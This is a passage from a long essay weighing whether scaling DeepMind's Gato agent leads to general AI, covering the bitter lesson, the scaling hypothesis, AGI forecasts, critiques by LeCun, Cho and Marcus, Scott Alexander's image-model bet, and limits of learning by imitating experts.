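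- In Go, programs took off once they combined search with learning from self-play, after years of effort to avoid the need for search.
- In speech recognition, statistical models trained on large amounts of data overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.
- In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other shapes.

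Sutton's explanation rests on the falling price of computation. Researchers usually work as if the computation available to them were fixed, so the obvious way to improve a system is to add what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but within a few years computation is cheaper and a simpler method can use far more of it. Built-in knowledge can then get in the way, because it makes the system more complicated and harder to scale. The lesson is bitter because the winning method leaves out the knowledge that researchers worked hardest to put in.

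*A Generalist Agent* cites this history to support Gato's design. Gato has no physics engine for its robots and no list of the objects in each game. If Sutton's pattern holds, specialist models may beat such a model at first but should eventually lose to it.

Still, the pattern does not show which general method will win or how much computation it will need. Sutton named two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. Gato used learning but did no search when choosing an action. Sutton closed the essay by asking for agents that can discover things as people can, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. A network that copies recorded experts does not fit that request well. The essay therefore supports the broad version of "scale" in de Freitas's thread, which includes online learning, better than it supports simply enlarging Gato.

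### Many games in one network

Gato also seemed to have overcome negative transfer, a problem for earlier generalist agents. A few years before, an agent trained on several Atari games at once often did worse at each game than an agent trained on that game alone.

One cause is that games score on very different scales. In reinforcement learning, a network commonly learns to predict the reward it will collect, and training reduces the square of its error. If the network is off by 10% in both a game worth 20 points and a game worth 20,000, the squared errors are 4 and 4 million, so training adjusts the shared parameters almost entirely to suit the second game. In 2018 DeepMind researchers reduced the problem with a technique called PopArt, which continually rescales each game's targets to a similar range and adjusts the network's final layer so that the rescaling doesn't disturb what the network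 has already learned. This let one network learn 57 Atari games together.

Gato learned Atari games together with mazes, robot control and web pages. Its developers mixed the data and trained a plain transformer on it, without special techniques for learning such different tasks together. To supporters of scaling, this looked like one more difficulty that researchers had tried to solve with such techniques and that disappeared in a large enough model.

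Size is not the only possible explanation, though. Gato predicted experts' actions instead of rewards, and its loss for a button press depended only on the probability it gave to the button the expert had pressed. A press in the 20,000-point game counted no more than a press in the 20-point game, so the problem that PopArt addressed never arose. Trial-and-error learning had still taken place, but mostly in the experts, which DeepMind had trained beforehand. The 79-million-parameter version also trained on the full mixture without special techniques. Gato therefore showed that one network could learn hundreds of skills from specialists that already had them, which was far from obvious in 2018, but not that scale had solved the harder problem of learning them all together by trial and error.

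### The trend from GPT-1 to GPT-3

Gato's scores and text were unimpressive in places, but supporters of scaling replied that the trend in performance mattered more than its current level. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had made the general argument two years earlier in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written after OpenAI released GPT-3. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple neural units and simple learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a large enough scale.

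The main evidence is a sequence of three language models. GPT-1, from 2018, was interesting mostly as a starting point for further training. GPT-2 wrote fluent text a year later. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could learn from examples in a prompt, an ability nobody had designed into it. Gwern admitted he had expected improvement to slow before 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 reached 175 billion with no visible slowdown. He added that standard test scores gave little indication of how different the model would be to use. GPT-3 did not hold the record on every task, but he thought the important question was whether the approach could be made to work, and it still had many obvious flaws to fix.

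Gato was slightly smaller than GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and largely lacked GPT-3's ability to learn from examples. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives GPT-3's training computation as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly 85 times as much as the largest Gato used. A supporter of scaling in 2022 could therefore say that Gato's failure to learn new control tasks from a prompt was to be expected at its size, and that a Gato the size of GPT-3 was affordable. Gwern had put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million, which is a lot for an academic laboratory but very little for a government or a large company.

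Gwern also offered an explanation of why scale should produce new abilities as well as more stored facts. In this account, a network contains many competing ways to predict its data, some of which memorise while others compute. Sums of two single digits are easy to memorise because there are only 100 cases. For numbers from 0 to 999 there are a million cases, but the method of adding column by column and carrying is no longer than before. As the data becomes larger and more varied, a general rule eventually becomes a simpler way to predict it than a table, and training selects the rule. The same reasoning applies to data containing thousands of slightly different tasks, where learning how to work out a task from examples is simpler than learning each one separately.

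He also found support for this outside language. In CoinRun, a simple platform game with randomly generated levels, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and did worse on others. Agents trained on thousands began to succeed on levels they had never seen.

This account is attractive but was largely speculative at the time, and Gwern described the underlying questions as heavily debated. It also suggests that a larger network needs more varied data, because extra parameters make it easier to memorise. Many of Gato's 604 tasks were closely related.

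### What the argument has to assume

Anyone who argues from Gato's three model sizes to general AI must assume that the improvement continues at larger sizes. The largest of the three models was about fifteen times the size of the smallest, while GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2. Expert-normalised scores also have a ceiling, so further progress would need a different measure. Supporters need not claim that this particular curve continues forever, but they do need another reason to expect progress beyond it, and the main one available is the precedent of language models.

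The supply of data is a more concrete difficulty. If developers had enlarged Gato to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and kept its ratio of 444 tokens per parameter, training would have taken about 78 trillion tokens, nearly 150 times as many as the original run. Even at the language-model rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it would have taken 3.5 trillion, almost seven times as many as the original. Language models could draw on text that people had already written, but people don't publish the motor torques of their daily activities, so developers have to train an expert agent or record a demonstrator to get control data.

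Reed and colleagues acknowledged that no web-scale dataset existed for control. They suggested several possible sources, including recordings of online games and of human drivers, and simulations in which a trained expert can generate as much data as needed. The largest source would be online video, which is nearly as easy to collect as text. But video doesn't record the button presses or motor commands behind what it shows, so a system like Gato would need a way to infer them. De Freitas wrote "INNOVATIVE DATA" in capital letters, which suggests that he also saw data as a central problem.

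Finally, the argument must assume that training on more tasks makes a network better at learning new ones. A network could play ten thousand games well and still need as many demonstrations for the next one as a network that had played none. Adding tasks would then make it more useful without making it more general. Greene's main objection was of this kind. Gwern's account of memorising and rules is an attempt to explain why this objection should fail at sufficient scale. Gato's block-stacking results give the assumption some support, but only the shapes of the blocks were new in those tests.

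These assumptions differ in how much they depend on Gato. The precedent of language models and the shortage of control data both existed by 2020. Gato showed that text, images and motor commands could share one simple training method. This removed a possible obstacle to reaching general AI through scaling, but it did not show that scaling leads there.

### How forecasts moved

Forecasts of general AI became earlier in 2022, but much of the change came before Gato. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported on 12 April, a month before Gato's release, that the site's expected date for the first general AI had become six years earlier, moving to 2036. Leong attributed this to a run of recent papers. Commenters on the post noted that the date had been as early as 2032 in 2020 and as late as 2047 in October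 2021. The number of forecasters had also grown from 284 to 354 in a month, so newcomers may have caused part of the shift.

The Metaculus question had an easy definition of general AI, which amounted to one system passing four tests that were already close to solved separately, so Gato was especially relevant to it. David Johnston, one of the forecasters, wrote in a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) that he had predicted 2034 when the community predicted 2042, and that he moved to 2026 on the news of Gato. His main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in a single system, and Gato settled it. His eight-year shift therefore reflected a change in his view of what laboratories would choose to build more than in his view of the power of scale. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who also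 forecasts AI progress, argued that Metaculus should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined components that others had published in the preceding years.

In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first...* (2020), 81 people predicted when the site's best forecasters would, on that day, expect general AI to arrive. When the question closed on 26 April, before Gato's release, their median answer was May 2035, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from May 2031 to October 2040. On 1 July, the best forecasters' actual answer was June 2030, nearly five years earlier than that median.

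Some of that gap may reflect Gato, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect. The top forecasters may already have favoured an earlier date in April. Other prominent systems also came out in the same weeks, including DeepMind's Flamingo, which answered questions about images, and Google's image generator Imagen. The forecast dates kept getting earlier, and by mid-2026 the median on Metaculus was September 2027 for a "weakly general" system and November 2030 for one meeting a stricter definition.

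## The case that scale is not enough

De Freitas's critics agreed that a larger Gato would not amount to general AI, but for different and sometimes conflicting reasons. The mildest objection came from Murray Shanahan, a DeepMind researcher, who saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation, the ability to handle new situations as well as people do. Marcus quoted this remark and agreed with it in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, his reply to de Freitas.

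Shanahan's point was about what Gato is evidence for, so it would hold even if scaling later turned out to work. It also fits the measurements, which did not show how size affects learning a different kind of task. A supporter of scaling could accept his point and cite language models as evidence instead.

### A console with 600 games

In his first article for The Next Web, Greene called Gato a bundle of narrow models, comparing it to a video game console that stores 600 games rather than a single game with 600 ways to play. He also quoted Mike Cook, of the research collective Knives and Paintbrushes, who said that switching between tasks that seem very different to people, such as writing text and moving a robot, is not so different from GPT-3 telling English from Python code. Cook added that Gato could not make a cup of tea or easily learn another ten or fifty tasks.

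The console comparison is wrong about how Gato was built. A console loads a separate program for each game, while Gato used the same weights for every task. But a network can devote different parts to different tasks, and it would then behave much like a console. Finding out whether Gato did this would require measuring whether training on some tasks helped with others, and Greene offered no such evidence.

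Greene's test for general AI was whether a system can learn new things without training. If "training" means changing the network's parameters, GPT-3 had already passed a simple version by picking up tasks from its prompt, though Gato had not. If it means any earlier experience, people fail too, because someone who learns the basics of tennis in an afternoon has already spent years running, gripping things and judging where a ball will land.

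Greene made a clearer version of the argument a month later, in an essay that The Wire Science also published as *DeepMind Gato and the Long, Uncertain Road To Artificial General Intelligence*. He wrote that a general AI should be able to obtain its own data, as a robot would if it learned tennis by swinging a racket. A transformer only draws inferences from data that someone has supplied. He expected general AI to need an entirely new conceptual approach and guessed that it would arrive in the early to mid 2100s. De Freitas had already listed online learning among the challenges of scaling. Both men therefore agreed that recorded data was not enough, but they disagreed about whether learning from experience was an engineering problem or required a new idea.

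### LeCun's missing concepts

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, joined the argument on 17 May. Choe (2022), in *AGI vs. Human-Level AI*, reprints his post in full. LeCun disliked the term AGI because even human intelligence is specialised, and preferred to speak of human-level AI. He thought researchers were making some progress towards it, and that scaling was "necessary but not sufficient" because some fundamental concepts were missing. Nobody knew how many, so nobody could predict how long human-level AI would take. He wanted new concepts that would allow machines to:

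- learn how the world works by observing it, as babies do
- learn to predict how their actions can influence the world
- learn hierarchical representations that support long-term predictions in abstract terms
- deal properly with the fact that the world is not completely predictable
- predict the effects of sequences of actions, so that they can reason and plan
- plan hierarchically, by breaking a complex task into subtasks.

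He added that all of this had to be compatible with gradient-based learning, the standard method of reducing a network's loss.

The items on abstraction and unpredictability are connected. Someone who sees a glass slide off a table can predict that it will break, but not where each piece will land. A system that has to predict every pixel of the next scene uses much of its capacity on details that nobody could foresee. LeCun wanted machines to make more abstract predictions, such as that the glass will break.

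Gato lacked several of these abilities. Its loss left out observations, so it was not trained to predict what would happen after an action, and it chose each action without comparing possible plans. Making the network larger would not have changed either fact. Gato's design therefore supports LeCun's objection better than it supports Greene's comparison.

A system could need the missing abilities and still benefit from scale. The RoboJEPA world models, which plan in roughly the way LeCun asked for, generally improved with more computation, as one would expect if scale is necessary but not sufficient. This would also fit de Freitas's broad use of "scaling". Much of the disagreement was therefore about how hard the remaining ideas would be to find. De Freitas thought the game was over, while LeCun wrote that there were obstacles to clear and that "we don't know how".

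LeCun also disagreed with other critics. His post lists several beliefs he did not share, including that explicit symbol manipulation is necessary and that a giant transformer trained on tokens would be enough. Choe agreed with most of the post but questioned whether learning must be gradient-based, noting that evolution produced intelligence and that evolutionary methods can also be powerful.

### Cho's argument from history

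The same question came up in a formal debate at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. The motion was "Progress towards achieving AI will be mostly driven by engineering not science". Sella Nevo, Maya Gupta and François Charton argued for it. Kyunghyun Cho led the opposition, with Ida Momennejad, Pulkit Agrawal and Sujoy Ganguly.

In *My opening statement at the ICML 2022 Debate*, Cho (2022) accepted that impressive engineering had made recent large models possible, but he argued that engineering would not be enough for what came next. He based this on history, saying that even the language models of 2022 depended on scientific ideas that no amount of engineering would have supplied.

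His first example was next-word prediction, which he traced to a 1950 paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Researchers at IBM revived it for machine translation from the late 1980s, and others later applied it to neural networks. The other examples were techniques that make deep networks trainable, and the arithmetic shows why they matter. To adjust an early layer, training works backwards from the error and multiplies by the slope of each later layer. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that networks once commonly used, has a slope of at most 1/4. Leaving the weights aside, the signal after 24 layers, the depth of the largest Gato, would be at most

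$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{24} \approx 4 \times 10^{-15}$$

of its original strength, so the early layers would learn almost nothing. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which two research groups showed to be promising around 2010, has a slope of 1 for any positive input. Shortcut connections help in another way. They add a layer's input to its output, giving x + f(x), whose slope is 1 plus the slope of f. The signal can then get through even when f contributes very little. Cho said that it took decades to arrive at these connections, starting with mathematical analysis in the early 1990s. He doubted that engineers would have found a way around the sigmoid by trial and error before the field gave up on deep networks.

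This is a good argument against the idea that scale alone produced GPT-3 or Gato. It is weaker as a forecast, because the need for new ideas before 2022 does not show that more were needed afterwards. Cho predicted that engineering would soon reach a point where only science could determine which direction to take, but he did not say what problem would cause this. His examples are also general methods that contain no task-specific knowledge, so Sutton could have used the same history to support the bitter lesson. Cho was also assigned his side of the debate, so he may have put the case more strongly than he otherwise would have.

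### Marcus on composition and symbols

Marcus made the most detailed case against scaling. He called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles", meaning scaling above everything, but conceded that the name was "not entirely fair", since de Freitas did not think making models bigger would be enough on its own. Marcus objected that, apart perhaps from "smarter memory", nothing in de Freitas's thread came from cognitive psychology, linguistics or philosophy.

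Marcus's main evidence was that models made errors with compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and how they are arranged. "A red cube on top of a blue cube" contains the same words as "a blue cube on top of a red cube", but describes a different scene. DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in April 2022, often confused the two. In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus described the same type of error in Google's newer Imagen, which drew astronauts riding horses when the prompt described a horse riding an astronaut.

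He described a similar problem with Gato in the Scientific American article *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*. Gato's first caption for a photograph of a baseball pitcher was correct, but another had a man throwing a ball at a pitcher, and a third included a batter and catcher who were not in the picture. The captions included people and objects that belong in a baseball game, but not always in the right roles. A single photograph is weak evidence about Gato, particularly as its first caption was correct.

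More systematic evidence came from Winoground, a test with 1,600 items. In each problem, the system must match two pictures to two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "plants surrounding a light bulb" and "a light bulb surrounding plants". Marcus (2022) reported in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* that none of the models tested did much better than chance, while people scored about 90%.

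Marcus thought the age of the problem was important. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Steven Pinker had pointed out similar failures in separate articles in 1988. Networks had since grown from tiny to enormous, but in Marcus's view the failures had not changed. He concluded that it was "sheer inductive folly" to infer from success on some problems that the same strategy would solve all of them. He gave the same answer to Sutton, whom he considered almost right about the past but not about the future. Even the past had exceptions, he argued, since nearly all ordinary software still depends on human knowledge that programmers wrote down. One exception was Flash Fill, a spreadsheet feature that uses classical programming techniques to learn from a single example.

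Marcus wanted AI to borrow from what is known about human thought, including the use of symbols. A symbolic system might represent the cubes as on(x, y), with x standing for the red cube and y for the blue one. Swapping x and y gives a different statement, and the same form works for objects the system has never encountered. Similarly, the same method works for multiplying two-digit and four-digit numbers, but according to Marcus, Google's Minerva model could multiply two-digit numbers and failed completely with four-digit ones. He took this as a sign that it had no abstract idea of multiplication. He proposed a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic tools, such as a long-term memory for storing and comparing statements.

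As of 2022, DALL-E 2's failure on the prompt about cubes was a fair reply to de Freitas's claim that large networks can handle symbols, but it is less convincing as evidence about scale. Marcus himself noted that an earlier OpenAI model did better on that prompt, so at least part of the failure came from DALL-E 2's design rather than a limit on all neural networks.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought that Marcus's record supported the opposite conclusion. In January 2020 Marcus had published a list of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong. Alexander, in *My Bet*, put nine of them to an advanced version of GPT-3 in June 2022, and it answered between five and seven correctly, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. He then tried six questions that the original GPT-3 had failed, and gave the newer version a score of 4.5. To check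 that OpenAI hadn't added Marcus's questions to the training data, he also tried his own questions similar to those in the first set.

Alexander described a cycle in which a critic finds trivial tasks that a model fails, says they require true intelligence, and then sees a larger model of the same kind do them within a year or two. He added that this did not prove Marcus wrong, because a chatbot could improve in many ways and still have nothing like human intelligence.

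Marcus's frequent co-author Ernest Davis found a flaw in the test, which Marcus reported in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. Alexander had asked only questions that the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the newer one had started to get wrong. Selecting questions this way can greatly exaggerate improvement, because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly. If someone collects its failures and asks the same model again, it will appear to have fixed about half of them without having improved. Davis tried the full set of questions that he and Marcus had used in 2020, and found a smaller improvement, with worse answers to some questions.

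Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but denied that the change was qualitative, arguing that the models still lacked an internal model of the world and were still easy to break. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures of reasoning in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined the bet because he also expected them to find many.

Both men expected GPT-4 to be better but still flawed, and they disagreed about what the flaws meant. In a second reply that month, Alexander argued that a small model's failure is poor evidence about a larger one. He used a figure of 100 trillion parameters for the human brain, about a thousand times GPT-3's, but called it the irresponsible answer because brains and networks do not correspond so neatly. GPT-2, which was far smaller than GPT-3, reasoned badly, and GPT-3 reasoned less badly. Alexander could not see how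 this showed that a brain-sized system would fail.

Alexander also doubted that a model of the world is a separate component that a mind either has or lacks. He gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73%, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He argued that the child was not missing a part of the brain that she would grow later, so adult reasoning may develop from the same pattern-matching as it becomes deeper. One child and a short list of questions can't establish this, and Alexander described himself as close to 50-50 on the theory.

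In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered that he had never claimed to have proof. He thought the failures of large models, after so much investment, were evidence that researchers should take other approaches seriously. He cited BIG-bench, a large set of tests for language models. The BIG-bench paper, which has 442 authors, reported that performance improved with scale on many tasks but not all, and concluded that progress would need new approaches as well as scale.

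Alexander and Marcus were closer in their probabilities than in their rhetoric. Alexander gave only a 40% chance that general AI would arrive without another paradigm shift, so he too thought that a new approach would probably be necessary. Marcus put the chance that one was needed at 90%. They were further apart on symbols. Marcus gave an 80% chance that general AI would need symbol manipulation, and took Alexander's figure to be 34%, which was probably too high. Alexander had given a 90% chance that general AI would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, and a 66% chance that it would do so without deliberately added symbolic systems. The 34% therefore combines his 24% for a descendant with such systems and his 10% for general AI that does not descend from that kind of deep learning at all.

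### The bet on image models

Alexander had meanwhile made a $100 bet with a reader called Vitor, who thought DALL-E 2's errors showed that it had no internal model of the world. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image generator five prompts and produce ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. Gwern would judge any dispute.

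Each prompt specified a style, a setting and a relation that was easy to get wrong. One described an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, but DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut.

In September 2022, three months into the three-year bet, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google staff had run the prompts through Imagen, replacing people with robots because Imagen would not draw human figures, and he counted three successes. Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI systems, showed the images to ten raters. The cat in a top hat was the only image that most of them accepted. They split evenly over whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and nobody thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. In a separate comparison, raters preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, so it was uncertain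 whether Imagen was even an improvement on DALL-E 2.

Marcus objected that five prompts were far too few and that one success in ten tries was too generous. The second point is easy to quantify. If a model gets a scene right with probability p per image, its chance of passing the prompt is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

which is just over one half when p is 7%. A model could therefore be wrong 93% of the time and still have an even chance of passing. Marcus also criticised Alexander for testing several models and highlighting the best one, and for ignoring Winoground. Alexander, in *Open Thread 245*, withdrew his claim after seeing the survey results, and the bet continued.

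Image models took longer to pass the next formal test than many people expected. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), the community forecast a 90% chance of yes, but the answer was no. Surge AI tested DALL-E 3 and found two successes, while Midjourney had none. By late 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four successes for Google's model. Alexander judged a similar set of Imagen 3 images and accepted three.

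On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT 4o. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander counted five successes out of five. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

| Scene | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022: Alexander | Imagen, September 2022: Surge AI | DALL-E 3, January 2024: correct images | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 |
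|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in a library, raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth | No | No | No | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| Man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | No | Yes | Yes | 9 of 10 | Yes |
| Child riding a llama with a bell on its tail | No | Yes | Split | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| Astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick | No | No | No | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| Farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | No | Yes | No | 2 of 10 | Yes |
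| **Prompts passed** | **0** | **3** | **1** | **2** | **5** |

Alexander reported that 4o produced all five images on the first try, which largely answers the complaint about ten attempts. A model with a one-in-five chance of getting each image right would get all five on the first try only about once in 3,000 times.

Vitor conceded but objected that Alexander had adjusted the terms and made public announcements without consulting him. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander agreed that this was bad behaviour and apologised.

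### What the bet settled

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that image generators had mastered compositionality. He argued that the five prompts had been public for three years and could have entered the training data, and that developers can patch a known failure without solving the general problem. He asked 4o for a new scene with five characters, among them a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one attempt, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

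Memorised prompts cannot explain all the progress. Alexander pointed to success on other prompts of similar difficulty, and Marcus himself found that 4o could draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. He judged it markedly better than DALL-E 2. Drawing that scene requires the same matching of colours, objects and positions that he had used in 2022 to show what was wrong with neural networks. His prediction that specific errors would disappear while the general ability stayed the same therefore looks mistaken for scenes of this size.

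The failures on the harder prompt still resemble the old ones. In 2022 the lipstick went on the astronaut because people wear lipstick and foxes don't. In 2025 the bicycle still had a wheel, as bicycles normally do. Both times, the system drew a common combination when the prompt described a rare one. Alexander also found that 4o could not get every detail right in a picture combining a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline, a raven and a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the model can access the prompt throughout.

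Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. A system with a general rule for combining parts shouldn't get worse so quickly as the number of parts grows, so these failures are consistent with his view that something is missing. They don't show that the missing part is symbolic, and the bet couldn't test that.

The bet also did not isolate the effect of scale. Its terms allowed any image generator, and the winning system differed from DALL-E 2 in design and training as well as resources. Alexander's win was therefore compatible with LeCun's view that progress needs new concepts and with Cho's view that it needs science. It counted against the narrower claim that image generators' errors in 2022 showed a limit that neural networks would not soon overcome.

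## Whether copying experts limits what scale can give

Gato learned its control tasks by copying agents that could already perform them. Critics objected that someone therefore had to solve a task before Gato could learn it, so a larger Gato would need more experts as well as more parameters. One participant in the online discussion thought a Gato with a hundred times the size, data and variety would be too difficult to build, so they gave a 95% chance that nobody would build one and expected researchers to look for another way to get training data.

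### How DeepMind made the demonstrations

DeepMind used different demonstrators for different domains. In the table, Muesli, D4PG, MPO, IMPALA and R2D2 are reinforcement-learning methods. CRR is a related method that learns from existing recordings and gives more weight to the actions that seem to have worked best.

| Source | Demonstrator | How it became able to do the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | A Muesli agent for each game | 200 million steps of play per game |
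| Sokoban | A Muesli agent | Trial and error |
| Control Suite | D4PG and MPO agents | D4PG learned from joint readings, MPO from camera images |
| DeepMind Lab | One IMPALA agent | Joint training on 18 tasks |
| BabyAI | A scripted bot | Extra information about each level, which the bot used to find the best solution |
| Meta-World | MPO agents | Practice with access to the exact state of the simulated physics |
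| Modular RL | D4PG agents, each for a single body | 30 training runs for each body |
| Procgen | An R2D2 agent for each game | Trial and error, mostly at the hard setting |
| Object manipulation | CRR agents | Training on human demonstrations, seen through a camera |

The agents Gato copied needed a lot of training. At 60 frames a second, 200 million Atari steps would take more than five weeks of continuous play, even if each step was a single frame. The 79 Atari tasks took 15.8 billion steps in total. The 38 walking bodies in Modular RL required 1,140 training runs, and their data made up about 8% of Gato's training samples.

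Training Gato itself was cheap by comparison. At roughly $2 an hour for each of its 256 chips, four days of training cost about $49,000, or a little over $80 per control task. That figure excludes what DeepMind spent on the experts.

Still, Gato did not need a separate expert for every task. One IMPALA agent demonstrated all 254 DeepMind Lab tasks, and one script demonstrated all 46 BabyAI levels. Together these make up about half of Gato's 596 control tasks. The IMPALA agent was already a generalist within DeepMind Lab. It had trained on only 18 tasks, so at least 236 of the 254 it demonstrated were new to it.

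The IMPALA agent may also have been a poor expert at some of those tasks, in which case Gato could score 100% by doing just as badly.

### Gato as a compression of its experts

Training one network to reproduce the behaviour of others is called distillation. Oliver Sourbut, who specialised in control problems, argued soon after publication that the term described Gato better than "generalist agent" did. He considered Gato no more general than the collection of experts it had copied, though he accepted that combining their skills in one network might be a useful new technique. He was playing devil's advocate, and he expected major advances in AI agents within the next two decades, but he did not think Gato was a step towards them.

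Sourbut also guessed that Gato might use a largely separate set of memorised skills for each domain. An Atari screen and a list of joint readings produce very different input, so the network's early layers could easily recognise the domain, and the later layers could then use the skills for it. If so, Gato would behave much like the console in Greene's comparison.

To test this, he suggested checking how early in the network a simple classifier could identify the domain from its internal activity. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because even a network that shared most of its skills across domains would have to distinguish playing a game from moving an arm. The additional held-out tasks he requested would give stronger evidence, since separately memorised skills should be of little use on a task that none of the experts had performed.

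It is also unclear whether Gato took up less space than the experts it copied, as a compression ordinarily would. Sourbut compared it with DQN, an earlier DeepMind method that learned Atari games by trial and error. DQN used a little over a million parameters per game, so 51 of its networks, one for each game in Gato's main Atari set, would together have less than a tenth of Gato's 1.18 billion parameters. Each also had a quarter of the playing experience of Gato's Atari experts. The comparison is unfair to Gato because its experts played better than DQN and its parameters also had to cover robots, mazes and text. Sourbut asked how large the actual experts were and how much compute they took to run, and suspected that Gato would compare badly with them.

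A machine-learning practitioner who writes as nostalgebraist made a more practical objection. Anyone who had trained a Gato from reinforcement-learning experts already had those experts, and could keep them in a storage folder with a script to load the right one. For a new task, they could fine-tune the expert from the most similar task. This avoids the compute needed to train Gato, and each step of fine-tuning takes less compute because the experts are usually smaller. It also starts from the most relevant skills, since training generally transfers best between similar tasks. Earlier research on the block-stacking problem had successfully done roughly this.

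nostalgebraist took it for granted that Gato would improve with scale, but doubted that it would ever be the best way to do anything. Kokotajlo replied that with a larger model and more tasks, he expected training on some tasks to start helping considerably with others. A single network would then have an advantage that no folder of separate experts could match. nostalgebraist answered that one could also train a network on a group of related tasks and leave out the rest, and expected the best mixture to fall somewhere between a single task and everything.

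Gwern challenged the assumption that the experts are available at all. Demonstrations can come from:

- people
- search programs that are too slow to use in practice
- hand-written programs that work only in narrow conditions
- agents that their owners have deleted or will not share
- agents that depend on information available only in a simulator
- huge numbers of clumsy or random attempts, from which someone keeps the few that succeed

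In all these cases, there is no convenient expert network to fine-tune, but a model like Gato can still learn from the recordings.

Gato's data partly supports both sides. DeepMind had trained networks for Atari, the Control Suite and Modular RL, so it could have fine-tuned those experts as nostalgebraist proposed. But the BabyAI demonstrator was a script, which cannot be fine-tuned, and people wrote the text and captions. Fine-tuning the nearest expert is also awkward when the new task has a different kind of input or output. A network built to control six motors has no output for a seventh, while Gato's token format could accommodate one. Reed and colleagues did not run the comparison nostalgebraist wanted, so it remains unknown whether the nearest expert would have learned the held-out tasks faster than Gato.

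### Whether an imitator can beat its teacher

The loss function shows what perfect imitation would achieve. Suppose that, after an observation o, the expert takes action a with probability π(a|o), and the network predicts that action with probability q(a|o). The average loss is

$$-\sum_a \pi(a\mid o)\log q(a\mid o) = H(\pi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

The first term, H, measures how unpredictable the expert is. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the expert's, and is zero only when they match. More parameters, data and computation can reduce the second term but not the first. Neither term includes rewards, so the network that minimises this loss copies the expert's mistakes along with its skill.

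An imitator can still play better than the expert it copies. Gwern pointed out that experts, especially people, sometimes make random mistakes. An expert who presses the right button 90% of the time would get through all 20 critical moments in a game only 12% of the time (0.9 to the power 20). An imitator that has learned these probabilities and always takes the most likely action would get through every time.

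Whether copying experts limits performance depends on how the imitator chooses its actions. Gato sampled its actions, and an imitator that samples in proportion to its predictions makes mistakes as often as the expert does. Choosing the most likely action instead can avoid the expert's occasional mistakes, but not the ones the expert makes consistently.

Gwern also argued that an imitator can combine the strengths of several experts. One chess player may be good at openings and another at endgames, and a network that learns from both could play both phases well. Gato had limited opportunity to do this, since for many tasks all the demonstrations came from one agent. The main exception was Modular RL, where the demonstrations came from 30 training runs for each body.

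An imitator can also learn which behaviour leads to high rewards. A Decision Transformer, a type of network related to Gato, trains on recordings that include the reward that followed, so the user can ask for actions that go with a high reward. Gato's control sequences contained only observations and actions, so a user could not make such a request. DeepMind favoured good behaviour more crudely, by discarding episodes with returns far below the expert's. Gwern was unsure from the paper whether Gato took rewards as input, but noted that they would be easy to add to a later model.

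Gwern cited Gato's scores as evidence that imitation can go beyond the expert. By his reading of a graph, Gato reached or exceeded 100% of the expert's score on about a third of the tasks. Reed and colleagues did not publish the individual figures, so it is hard to tell how many tasks were clearly above 100%. On a task with a maximum score, Gato could hardly do better than an expert that nearly always succeeds. In the object-manipulation tasks, Gato also had better information than its teachers, because the CRR agents learned from camera images while Gato received the exact state of the simulated physics.

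Gwern's other example was block stacking, where Gato beat the expert after fine-tuning on 100 or 1,000 episodes. With 5,000 episodes, its performance fell slightly. As nostalgebraist noted, the expert had trained only on other shapes, while the fine-tuned Gato had seen demonstrations with the test shapes. Gato's advantage therefore doesn't show that it had surpassed a teacher with the same preparation.

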